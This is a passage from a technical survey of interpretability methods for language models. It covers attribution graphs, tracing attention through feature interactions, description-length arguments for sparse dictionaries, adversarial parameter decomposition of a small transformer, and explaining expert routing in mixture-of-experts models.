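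Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes and count them as errors. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes, with a completeness of 0.58. The published diagrams are simpler still, with features grouped by hand under a single label. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score these diagrams because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull steps. Such diagrams can be scored, though, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, applies both scores to grouped features alone.

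### What a high score leaves out

The scores measure how much influence the errors have, but the errors' content remains unknown. When the model refused a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the garbled tokens were errors, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder probably did badly because such text was rare in its training data. Failing on such text is a serious weakness in an account that is supposed to hold for any input.

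A high score also does not show that the features interact as the original model's parts do. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect on other features was 0.72. They also disturbed the original model and the corrected copy in the same way. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. These tests support using the graphs as approximate descriptions of the original model over a few layers.

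The graph includes only active features, so some causes are missing. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally on, and features for familiar names turn them off. Explaining why the model answered a question requires knowing that the "can't answer" features were off and what suppressed them.

The largest omission is attention. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. This omission lowers neither score, because the edges include the fixed attention weights. A transformer with no feed-forward parts would have no transcoder errors, so both scores would be 1 even though the graph explained none of its attention patterns.

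### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to fill this gap. A head's score for a pair of positions, before the softmax, is a product of the two stream vectors with a fixed matrix between them. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

score(i, j) = Σ a_m(i) · a_n(j) · (v_m · W_QK v_n) + terms for biases and errors

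The sum runs over every pair of a feature m at the attending position and a feature n at the position it attends to. Their activations are a_m and a_n, their directions are v_m and v_n, and W_QK combines the query and key matrices. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph to identify which heads to examine.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" in the input to these heads, the model guessed other typical aunts' names. They had to do this for 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when only a few change.

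The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and another set does so if it doesn't. Haiku does not seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. The same heads appear to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. This agrees with other recent work that identified "consistency heads" in open-source models.

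These explanations account for the score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept a head from attending to other positions. The lists are also long, because if 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions.

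Explaining attention also made the account of the feed-forward parts worse. To separate the heads' contributions, the researchers needed features at every layer, and they used sparse autoencoders on the stream because the alternatives they tried accumulated too much error. Without transcoders, the steps through the feed-forward parts are no longer linear, and an edge may hold only for inputs close to the prompt it came from. Errors also remain. On a multiple-choice question about the Second World War, the researchers found that heads attend to the right option because of "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid most of how the model arrived at those features. Kamath and colleagues offer case studies and do not estimate what share of attention they can explain. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a tool for inspecting attention heads across many texts,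 which should help researchers see whether a head does the same job in other contexts.

### Rules for attention features

A global account of attention needs rules that hold for every text. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head, then used the weights to find pairs of input features that turn on each output feature.

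The simplest kind of rule is a skip-gram, such as one where the feature is active if "If" occurred earlier and the current token is "then". An absence rule describes what turns a feature off. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" appears in the text, because "twitter" draws the head's attention away. Counting rules depend on how often a word occurs. The researchers found only a few, including one for a feature that becomes more active as "games" is repeated.

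The test covered 100 features per head. Friedman and colleagues report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, though the rules fit less well in later layers. Absence rules are common, but the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority. Adding one to four distracting words to first-layer examples weakened the features, as the absence rules predict.

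This test was rather easy. The positive examples were the 100 texts on which a feature was most active, and the negative ones were 100 texts on which it was off, so the test left out weak activations. Using equal numbers of each also makes the rules look more accurate than they would be in ordinary text. If a rule flags every real case and 5 per cent of the others, 95 per cent of the cases it flags in a balanced test are correct, but in ordinary text only about 2 per cent would be for a feature active on one token in 1,000.

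The rules are also not obviously shorter than the weights. Naming two input features out of 25,000 takes about 29 bits, so 100 rules take 2,900 bits per output feature. A GPT-2 head has 196,608 weights, or 3.1 million bits at 16 bits each, and the rules for about 1,080 features would take just as many bits. This count leaves out both dictionaries. Beyond the first layer, the inputs are features that also need a description, which is incomplete if the earlier feed-forward parts are left out.

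### Counting the bits of a sparse code

Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers should choose dictionaries by description length instead of making them as sparse as possible. The number of bits needed to send one token's activations is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each activation, and D is the size of the dictionary. This formula gives the 1,405 bits per token for GPT-2's dictionary of 25,000 features, 65 of them active.

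A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same accuracy, but identifying each one takes more bits. With a million features, each active one takes about 27 bits instead of 21.6, so the wider dictionary would have to use only 52 active features to match the narrower one's total. A very narrow dictionary needs fewer bits to identify each feature, but many activations have to be sent.

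Ayonrinde and colleagues measured the trade-off on images of handwritten digits. They trained sparse autoencoders of different widths to the same reconstruction error (0.015), rounded the activations to about 5 bits, and compared the code lengths. Wide autoencoders with few active features learned something close to whole digits, while narrow ones learned small fragments. The code was shortest at an intermediate width, where the features resembled pen strokes and could be reused in several digits. This is encouraging because choosing the shortest code led to sensible features without anyone rating them, but images of digits are very different from a language model's activations.

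The same reasoning helps decide when a dictionary has split a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general "say 'during'" feature using twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. If two properties each occur on 10 per cent of tokens, independently, one feature for each takes 0.938 bits per token on average. Using three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", lowers the average number active from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the total to 0.954 bits. If the two properties instead occur together on 9 per cent of tokens, the three features take only 0.598 bits. Maximising sparsity would therefore lead to the split in both cases, but the split shortens the description only when the properties nearly always occur together.

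A code can also become shorter because it has less to reproduce. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) use a dictionary of features to describe the average activation over a turn of conversation in a 7-billion-parameter model. The dictionary uses 128 features per turn, where an ordinary one uses 128 per token. Its error is 9.7 per cent on the averages. On individual tokens its error is 180 per cent, which is worse than guessing zero everywhere, compared with 16 per cent for the ordinary dictionary. The features convey a reply's topic or tone well, but they can't describe what a layer does token by token.

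Much of the saving also disappears if the code has to be exact. GPT-2's sparse code leaves out 7 per cent of the variance, so the errors have about 0.26 times the standard deviation of the original activations. Sending the errors at the same precision takes about 3,900 bits per token, roughly 1.9 bits less for each of the 768 numbers than sending the activations themselves. Adding the code's 1,405 bits brings the total to about 5,300, barely less than the 5,376 for the raw activations.

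Even from an exact code, the receiver would learn only which features were active on each token, not how the layer computed them. Two layers with different weights could produce the same activations on every text in the sample. To describe the computation, the sender would also have to include whatever turns the layer's input into the features and a rule for where each head attends.

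## A four-layer language model: attention and feed-forward weights split together

Sparse features describe a layer's activations, but researchers need separate tools to explain its attention. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. The attention and feed-forward parts of a layer both consist of weight matrices, so one method can divide them into components of the same kind. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to every layer of a small language model at once.

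Their method is the third version of an approach from 2025. In the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues split a network's full list of weights into several lists of the same length that add up to the original. They used gradients to estimate which lists mattered on each input. Each list took up as much memory as the whole network, so the method was practical only for toy models. The second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, splits one matrix at a time into very simple matrices and identifies which of them matter by weakening the others at random.

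Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs applied the second version to a toy model of induction and to a single layer of GPT-2 small. But nobody had measured whether these decompositions hold up under the most damaging ablations instead of random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the decompositions do not hold up without special training, and that an optimiser could find ablations that made the predictions worse than random. They therefore trained the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), against such ablations.

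### Splitting a matrix into simple parts

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and the team trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text. Its stream has 768 numbers, and each layer has six attention heads and 3,072 neurons. The team decomposed the 24 matrices inside the layers, which hold about 28 million weights, and left the embeddings alone. They wrote each matrix as a sum:

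W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each term U_c V_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of its input with V_c and outputs U_c multiplied by the result. If V_c is (1, 0) and U_c is (2, 3), the input (4, 5) gives a dot product of 4 and an output of (8, 12). A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder Δ is the weight matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents.

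The decomposition should meet four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- As few subcomponents as possible matter on any one input.
- Any set of subcomponents that includes those few is enough to produce the original output.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

The remainder meets the first requirement automatically, much as an error node makes a sparse reconstruction exact. But an error node stays in place during tests, whereas VPD treats the remainder as unimportant on every input, so the network should work without it.

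A second neural network estimates which subcomponents matter. For every token, it gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. In a test, the researchers then multiply the subcomponent by a strength

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 may stay, disappear or remain in part, and the output should not change.

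Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to reduce a weighted sum of five losses:

loss = 0.5 · L_adversarial + 0.5 · L_random + 0.0002 · L_importance + 0.0001 · L_frequency + 10⁷ · L_remainder

L_random and L_adversarial both measure the KL divergence between the original network's predictions and those of the weakened network. L_random uses random values of r, while L_adversarial uses values that an optimiser selects to maximise the divergence. L_importance sums the importances on each token, each raised to a power that falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. L_remainder is the average squared entry of Δ.

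The loss includes L_frequency because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. Some subcomponents seemed to do one job when their reading was positive and another when it was negative. Splitting such a subcomponent in two does not reduce the number of important subcomponents per token, so L_importance does not favor the split. L_frequency multiplies each importance by log₂(1 + n), where n is roughly the number of tokens in the batch on which the subcomponent matters. A subcomponent that matters on 512 tokens contributes 512 × log₂ 513 ≈ 4,609 to L_frequency. Two that matter on 256 tokens each contribute about 4,099 together, so L_frequency favors the split.

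The logarithm comes from an argument about description length. An error in a frequently used subcomponent affects more predictions, so describing that subcomponent to someone else would take more bits. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the exact form largely by trial and error.

### Removing parts in every combination

Suppose subcomponent A raises the score of the correct token by 5 and subcomponent B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who tested only the removal of all supposedly unused parts at once could call both unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the score by 5. The third requirement covers every combination, so VPD has to count both as important. This prevents the kind of cancellation that lets false hypotheses pass causal scrubbing.

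Random strengths would often catch a pair like this, but are much less effective when there are many small effects. Suppose 1,000 subcomponents each change a score by 0.1, half upwards and half downwards. At random strengths, the total typically shifts by about 0.9. An optimiser that keeps the positive ones and removes the negative ones shifts it by 50.

The stricter requirement also rules out a decomposition that is really a lookup table. Such a decomposition would have a separate component for every training text, with weights chosen to produce the right output on that text, and would label all the other components unimportant there. It would pass a test that keeps only the important component, even though its components would have nothing to do with how the network works. It would fail when some of the other components stay switched on.

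For the same reason, explanations of single inputs should combine into broader ones. If one set of subcomponents is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together should work on both. The sparse features in an attribution graph are not guaranteed to combine this way. If the requirement held exactly, a researcher could build a global description from explanations of single prompts.

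Yet an adversary with complete freedom would be too strict a test. In the example with 1,000 small effects, the subcomponents might belong to circuits that the network is not using, and their effects might be interference that normally averages out. Bushnaq and colleagues would like to call these circuits unimportant. So when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, which forces it to exploit systematic faults rather than the noise on one text.

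They concede that the unused circuits are slightly involved in the output. A description that omits them is therefore only mostly faithful, though it is far shorter and rarely makes a wrong prediction. They don't know how much robustness to demand, but suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations someone would realistically perform. That standard is reasonable for a researcher who wants to edit the model, but it doesn't establish how the layer behaves on arbitrary inputs.

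### How well the parts reproduce the model

The team gave the 24 matrices 38,912 subcomponents, but after training only 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. On an average token, 205 of these matter, or between eight and nine per matrix. The table shows how well the network predicts held-out text depending on which subcomponents stay in place. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

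| What stays in the network | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The remainder hardly matters, which is a good result because it is the only part of the 24 matrices left unaccounted for. Removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents raises the loss more, by 0.23 nats, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about a fifth. That increase is modest for a description with 205 parts per token, but the model had already reached the resulting loss after an eighth of its training, so the description misses as much improvement as the model made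 in the other seven eighths.

Adversarial ablation does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. If these figures are in nats, as is customary, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. The network can therefore do much worse than guessing uniformly, even with every important subcomponent at full strength. The third requirement holds only against a weak adversary, though Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is achievable.

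They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. When each method used its standard training objective, VPD lost less performance for a given number of active parts. It kept this advantage when the count was adjusted for some parts having more parameters than others.

The comparison favoured VPD because transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's activations, while VPD is trained on the final output. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD no longer did better. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

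But those transcoders worked only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained to reproduce each feed-forward part from the original model's activations, and they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations that already contained errors from earlier layers. VPD's figures hardly changed between conditions. This is fairly strong evidence that the transcoders had partly learned to correct each other's errors, while the subcomponents stayed closer to what the original layers do.

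VPD also does not split concepts more finely as its capacity grows. The team trained versions with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. By a stricter count than the one above, each version used between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

The number of subcomponents is stable, but the subcomponents themselves only partly match from run to run. The team repeated the decomposition from different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the reading and writing directions taken separately, and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Unrelated subcomponents would score about 0.01. Per-layer transcoders with their usual training agreed more closely across runs, scoring 0.81 on their feature directions.

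Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms. If so, VPD has a version of the problem Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks, where many explanations passed the same tests.

### Looking back one token

Several attention heads can share a single job, which makes it hard to explain them one at a time. A VPD subcomponent covers a whole query or key matrix, and so all six heads in a layer. The attention score in head h then splits into one term for each pair of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent k:

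score_h(i, j) = Σ (V_c · x_i) · (U_c,h · R U_k,h) · (V_k · x_j)

The vectors x_i and x_j are the normalised stream vectors at the attending position and the position it attends to. U_c,h and U_k,h are the sections of the writing directions that belong to head h, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The formula leaves out the remainder and a constant scale. The first and last factors depend on the text. A researcher can calculate the middle one once for all texts, because it depends only on the weights, the head and the distance.

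In the model's second layer, head 1 gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend to it a good deal. The team traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent, number 316, and one key subcomponent, number 329, which matter on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens respectively. In several heads, their middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

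When the researchers removed query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. This is good evidence that the heads share one mechanism for attending to recent tokens. The heads seem to collect different information, since they mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, but this evidence is weaker because most of the measured overlaps were close to what random matrices would give.

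Another pair in this layer shows why a strong reading alone does not make a subcomponent important. Query subcomponent 308 reads strongly on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", because it pairs with two key subcomponents that respond to those words. The mechanism is crude, and in some texts a verb attends back to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

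The whole layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents. These make 720 pairs, far fewer than the 105 million query-key weights that Turner and colleagues had to consider for their one-layer model. But each pair has a different curve over distance in each of six heads, and the softmax still makes the pairs compete. The readings V · x also need explaining, because they depend on everything the first layer has written to the stream.

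### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues studied single predictions to see how the layers work together. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, first with adversarial ablation and then without it.

Without the adversary, six subcomponents are enough to predict "her", and they form two clear paths. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through attention in the fourth layer. The other two, in the third layer's feed-forward part, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Together, the six give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the original model's. They also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

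The diagram is only a partial explanation, though it is small and sensible enough to be mistaken for a full one. The six subcomponents can produce the answer by themselves, but they don't suppress the paths that lead to other answers. When an optimiser chose which of the other subcomponents to weaken, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

The search with the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, including nearly all of the six. The probability under adversarial ablation was then 0.443, so even this set is incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150. They argue that other methods for finding circuits probably have the same weakness, because most of them remove unused parts in only one way. This is plausible, but they demonstrate the weakness only on a few prompts in one small model.

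Tracing a prediction in this way still gives a local explanation. A graph of the 150 subcomponents records how strongly each influences the next, estimated from gradients on this prompt. Nobody could run the graph in place of the model, because it doesn't contain the functions that compute one subcomponent's activity from another's. Gradients can also understate a subcomponent's influence. If a head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change in an attention score has almost no effect, but removing the subcomponent behind that score might have a large one.

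### Editing the weights by hand

Someone who understands a part of a network should be able to change it and predict the result. The team tested this with several subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed the output of one of these subcomponents so that the model would complete every emoticon as the surprised face ":o".

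The new matrix is

W′ = W − (U + α · u_o / ‖u_o‖) Vᵀ

where u_o is the output direction for the token "o" and α sets the size of the change. This removes the old writing direction U and puts −α · u_o / ‖u_o‖ in its place. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons, and the two negatives cancel. No training was involved, and the edited model did favour "o" in the right places.

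Goodfire's team compared the edit with fine-tuning small additions to the same matrix on either 10 or 947 examples. With 947, fine-tuning did better than the edit both on nearby tokens and on text in general. With 10, it did better on nearby tokens but worse on text in general. Fine-tuning had help from the decomposition, though, because the team used the subcomponent to find the training examples. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the edit's side effects as similarly low to those of fine-tuning, with a remaining gap in performance, which is more favorable to the edit than the detailed results are.

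The edit shows that this subcomponent's description is roughly accurate. The edit is weak evidence about the other 9,971, since the researchers deliberately picked a task that a few subcomponents seemed to handle exclusively.

### Is the description shorter than the weights?

Each subcomponent of an attention matrix requires 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers, and each subcomponent of a feed-forward matrix requires 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. The 9,972 subcomponents in use therefore require between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many come from each type of matrix. The original matrices contain 28 million weights.

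According to the published counts, the second layer uses 386 attention subcomponents and 462 feed-forward ones. Describing them takes about 2.4 million numbers, about a third as many as the layer's 7.1 million weights. This is one of the few descriptions of a whole language-model layer that are clearly shorter than the layer and made of parts people can often interpret.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The loss of 2.72 is for a network that uses 121 million numbers to keep all 38,912 subcomponents, including the ones that hardly ever matter. The paper gives no loss for a network rebuilt from the 9,972 alone. The researchers also trust their decomposition of the second layer least. They say it may be "somewhat pathological", partly because the layer's feed-forward subcomponents interact so much.

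The short per-token description also depends on the importance network, which selects the roughly 205 subcomponents that matter. This network is an eight-layer transformer with about 539 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to describe. It uses the original model's activations and information from later tokens, so it can't predict which subcomponents will matter before the model has run. Nobody has explained how it selects them. A researcher could avoid using the network by keeping every subcomponent on, but would lose the sparsity that makes the description short.

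The method also groups subcomponents that tend to matter together into larger components, again using description length as the criterion. The score includes a penalty for each rank-one matrix in a group, which the researchers did not tune carefully. They rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were usually clear enough.

### Parts without a clear job

A language model wrote a short label for each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents, using 30 example texts for each. Many of the labels are specific, such as "opening parentheses, brackets, braces, and quotes". For other subcomponents, the model found no specific pattern. One label reads "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern", and another describes its subcomponent only as active on most tokens.

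Some labels are also wrong or incomplete. Two query subcomponents in the second layer respond mainly to the start of a text, but their labels omit this. The researchers could not make sense of one of the subcomponents that help the model close an angle bracket, even by hand.

In a test of coherence, another language model had to spot the one text out of five on which a subcomponent was not important. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained the usual way, as long as the test ignored importances below 0.1. Such a test shows that the other four texts have something in common, but not what the subcomponent contributes to the layer's output or whether its label would predict its importance on a new text.

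Forum readers raised a more basic objection, that the method depends on different parts of the network being needed on different tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method can find parts that are active on nearly every token, such as the pair that looks back one token. He accepted that it would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if they all run on every token.

The difficulty arises because splitting a subcomponent lowers the training loss only if the two halves matter on different tokens. If both matter on every token, the split raises the loss. An always-active subcomponent could therefore do several jobs that training did not separate. This matters for a full account of a layer because some of what the layer does may be needed on every token.

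### Short weights and long computations

Even a perfect list of subcomponents would leave much of the feed-forward part unexplained. The subcomponents of the first matrix all feed the same 3,072 neurons, and each neuron's response depends on the sum of their contributions. If one subcomponent adds 3 to a neuron's input and another adds −2, ReLU outputs 1, whereas applying it to each contribution separately would give 3 and 0. The model uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that combines contributions in much the same way, so in principle every subcomponent could change the effect of every other.

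Bushnaq and colleagues think the real interactions are simpler. Two unrelated circuits would disrupt each other if they interacted strongly, so training should tend to keep their interactions weak. As a first check, they measured how often two subcomponents are important on the same token while sending large inputs to the same neurons. Most pairs scored far lower than a subcomponent paired with itself. The exceptions were mainly pairs within groups that work together, or pairs that included one of a few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything.

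This is encouraging, but the measure is crude. It shows where interactions could occur but not what function the neurons compute or how much an interaction changes the output. Many weak interactions could also add up, and no test so far rules that out.

The modular addition networks show how large this gap can be. Decomposing their weights might have revealed the few directions the neurons write along, but not the integral that Yip and colleagues used to explain what the neurons compute.

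Bushnaq and colleagues say much the same about their own method. VPD searches for a short description of the weights that matter on each input, which they call "merely a proxy measure" for their goal, a short description of the computation those weights perform. They have no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Their rank-one rule and frequency penalty are guesses that worked well enough in practice.

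## Mixture-of-experts layers: explaining the choice of expert

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed sends every token through the same feed-forward weights. Many of the largest language models instead use mixture-of-experts layers, where a router chooses experts for each token, and that choice also needs explaining.

### What the router computes

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and every token uses four experts per layer. Its stream vector has 2,880 numbers. The router is a matrix W_r with one row for each expert. It turns the normalised stream vector x into 32 scores, and only the four experts with the highest scores run:

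s = W_r x

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), summed over the four selected experts

y = Σ g_i E_i(x), over the same four

E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and y is what the layer adds to the stream. If the four highest scores are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the weights g are 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. An expert with a score of 0.49 comes fifth and contributes nothing. (Some models apply the softmax to all the experts before selecting, which changes the weights but not the choice.)

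There are 32 × 31 × 30 × 29 / 24 = 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so one choice carries at most log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits. Over 24 layers, that is about 363 bits per token. The real figure must be lower, because some sets are more common than others and choices at different layers are related. The stream vector takes 46,080 bits at 16 bits per number, about 3,000 times as many as a single choice.

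The router is also tiny. It has 32 × 2,880 = 92,160 weights, while the model card's totals imply about 797 million feed-forward weights and 27 million attention weights per layer. Given the stream vector, the router's weights are enough to calculate the choice of expert exactly. They are therefore a short and faithful description of the router, but they don't show what kinds of text lead to which expert.

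### What each expert is chosen for

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) compares two hypotheses about how experts specialise. Under domain specialisation, each expert handles one coherent subject, such as medicine. Under superposed specialisation, each expert handles many narrow, unrelated kinds of input.

They give two reasons to expect the second. Features that are rarely active together can share an expert without interfering with each other, just as they can share neurons in ordinary superposition. Developers also usually train the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, spreading tokens evenly sends tokens on the same subject to different experts.

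To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted each expert's selection and sorted written descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an expert's 20 features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. If experts specialised by domain, Lasy and colleagues would expect a single cluster. That criterion is rather strict, since features for anatomy, drugs and diagnoses could easily fall into different clusters although all are medical. Even so, the descriptions of an expert's features are hard to fit into any one subject. For example, an expert in layer 12 handles words for bruises and other injuries, punctuation in code, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

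Lasy and colleagues also ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code, through the model. Most experts received a mix of sources close to the mix in the full set of tokens. This is further evidence that experts don't specialize in broad subjects, at least where subjects match sources.

RouterInterp, their method, turns such features into a description of each expert. It starts from the margin by which an expert's score exceeds the score it has to beat:

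margin of expert i = s_i − (fourth-highest score among the other experts)

If the margin is positive, the router selects the expert. For each active feature, the method uses a gradient to estimate how much the feature adds to the margin. If the margin is 0.3 and a feature adds 0.5, the margin without that feature would be −0.2 and the router would not select the expert. The method averages a feature's positive contributions over tokens that went to the expert, subtracts the same average over tokens that did not, and keeps the 45 features with the largest differences. No two experts may share a feature.

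For each feature, a language model then reads texts where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and texts where the feature is active but the router does not select it. It uses the contrast to write a single description of when the router selects the expert. Going from 25 features to 45 makes the description about 90 tokens longer and raises its score by only about 0.03, so Lasy and colleagues stopped there.

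Although the text is compact, writing down the features it relies on, 45 directions for each of 32 experts, would take about 4.1 million numbers, 45 times as many as the router contains.

### How many choices stay unpredicted

To score a description of an expert, Lasy and colleagues gave another language model 100 short texts with some tokens highlighted. The router had sent the highlighted tokens to the expert in 15 of the texts and never selected the expert in the other 85. The model had to use the description to decide which group each text belonged to.

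The score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are right) and recall (the share of the 15 that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flagging every text gives a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.26. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-20b. The last column comes from a different test, in which a simple classifier uses the feature activations, without any text, to predict whether an expert is selected for each token.

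| Layer | Lookup of common tokens | RouterInterp description | Classifier on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.295 | 0.531 | 0.569 |
| 8 | 0.300 | 0.509 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 0.278 | 0.456 | 0.730 |
| 16 | 0.305 | 0.516 | 0.439 |
| 20 | 0.315 | 0.448 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.492 | 0.646 |

RouterInterp's reported gain of about 65 per cent compares its score of 0.492 with the token lookup's 0.299. The lookup flags a text if a highlighted token is among the 100 that most often go to the expert, and it hardly beats flagging everything. Descriptions that a language model wrote without features, from either pairs of adjacent tokens or whole passages, are a stronger baseline. Both kinds scored 0.417, so features improved the score by about 18 per cent. On OLMoE-1B-7B, a smaller model, RouterInterp scored 0.602.

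Lasy and colleagues do not report how many individual routing decisions their descriptions fail to predict. For a version with slightly sparser features, average precision was 0.47 and average recall 0.64. On a typical set of 100 texts, the model would then find about 9.6 of the 15 that went to the expert, miss 5.4, and wrongly flag about 11 others. That makes about 84 correct answers, one fewer than it would get by always answering "no". (Always answering "no" has an F1 of zero, which is a good reason to use F1 here.)

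If the classifier's false positives and false negatives are equally common, its F1 equals the share of selections it predicts correctly. By this rough estimate, it would identify an average of about 3.2 of the four experts chosen for each token at layer 20, and 1.8 at layer 16. It would miss about a fifth of the selections at layer 20 and more than half at layer 16, even with the features' exact activations. The classifier does best at layer 20, where the descriptions do worst, so putting the features into words probably loses a good deal of information.

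### Experts as narrow specialists

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are more optimistic. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, they argue that an expert is a natural unit of explanation because its neurons are cleaner than those of an ordinary feed-forward part and the router sends it a restricted range of tokens.

They tested the claim about neurons on 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX, a typesetting language. For each concept, they trained classifiers on only k neurons of a feed-forward part or expert, with k from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept, but if the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread over many neurons that probably represent other concepts too.

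Classifiers using a single neuron from an expert often came close to their best score, while those using a single neuron from a dense model did much worse. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters active per token. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts on each token.

The comparison favoured experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tried every expert in every layer and kept the best one for each concept, whereas a dense model has only one feed-forward part per layer to try. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received, so a neuron could appear to detect a concept cleanly even if many examples of that concept went to other experts. This restriction is reasonable for describing an expert, which never processes the other tokens, but it doesn't show how the whole layer handles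 the concept.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion for neurons, though. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases. In dense models, the neuron that seemed best for a phrase was almost never most active on that phrase. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, it was most active on the phrase in 20.1 per cent of cases.

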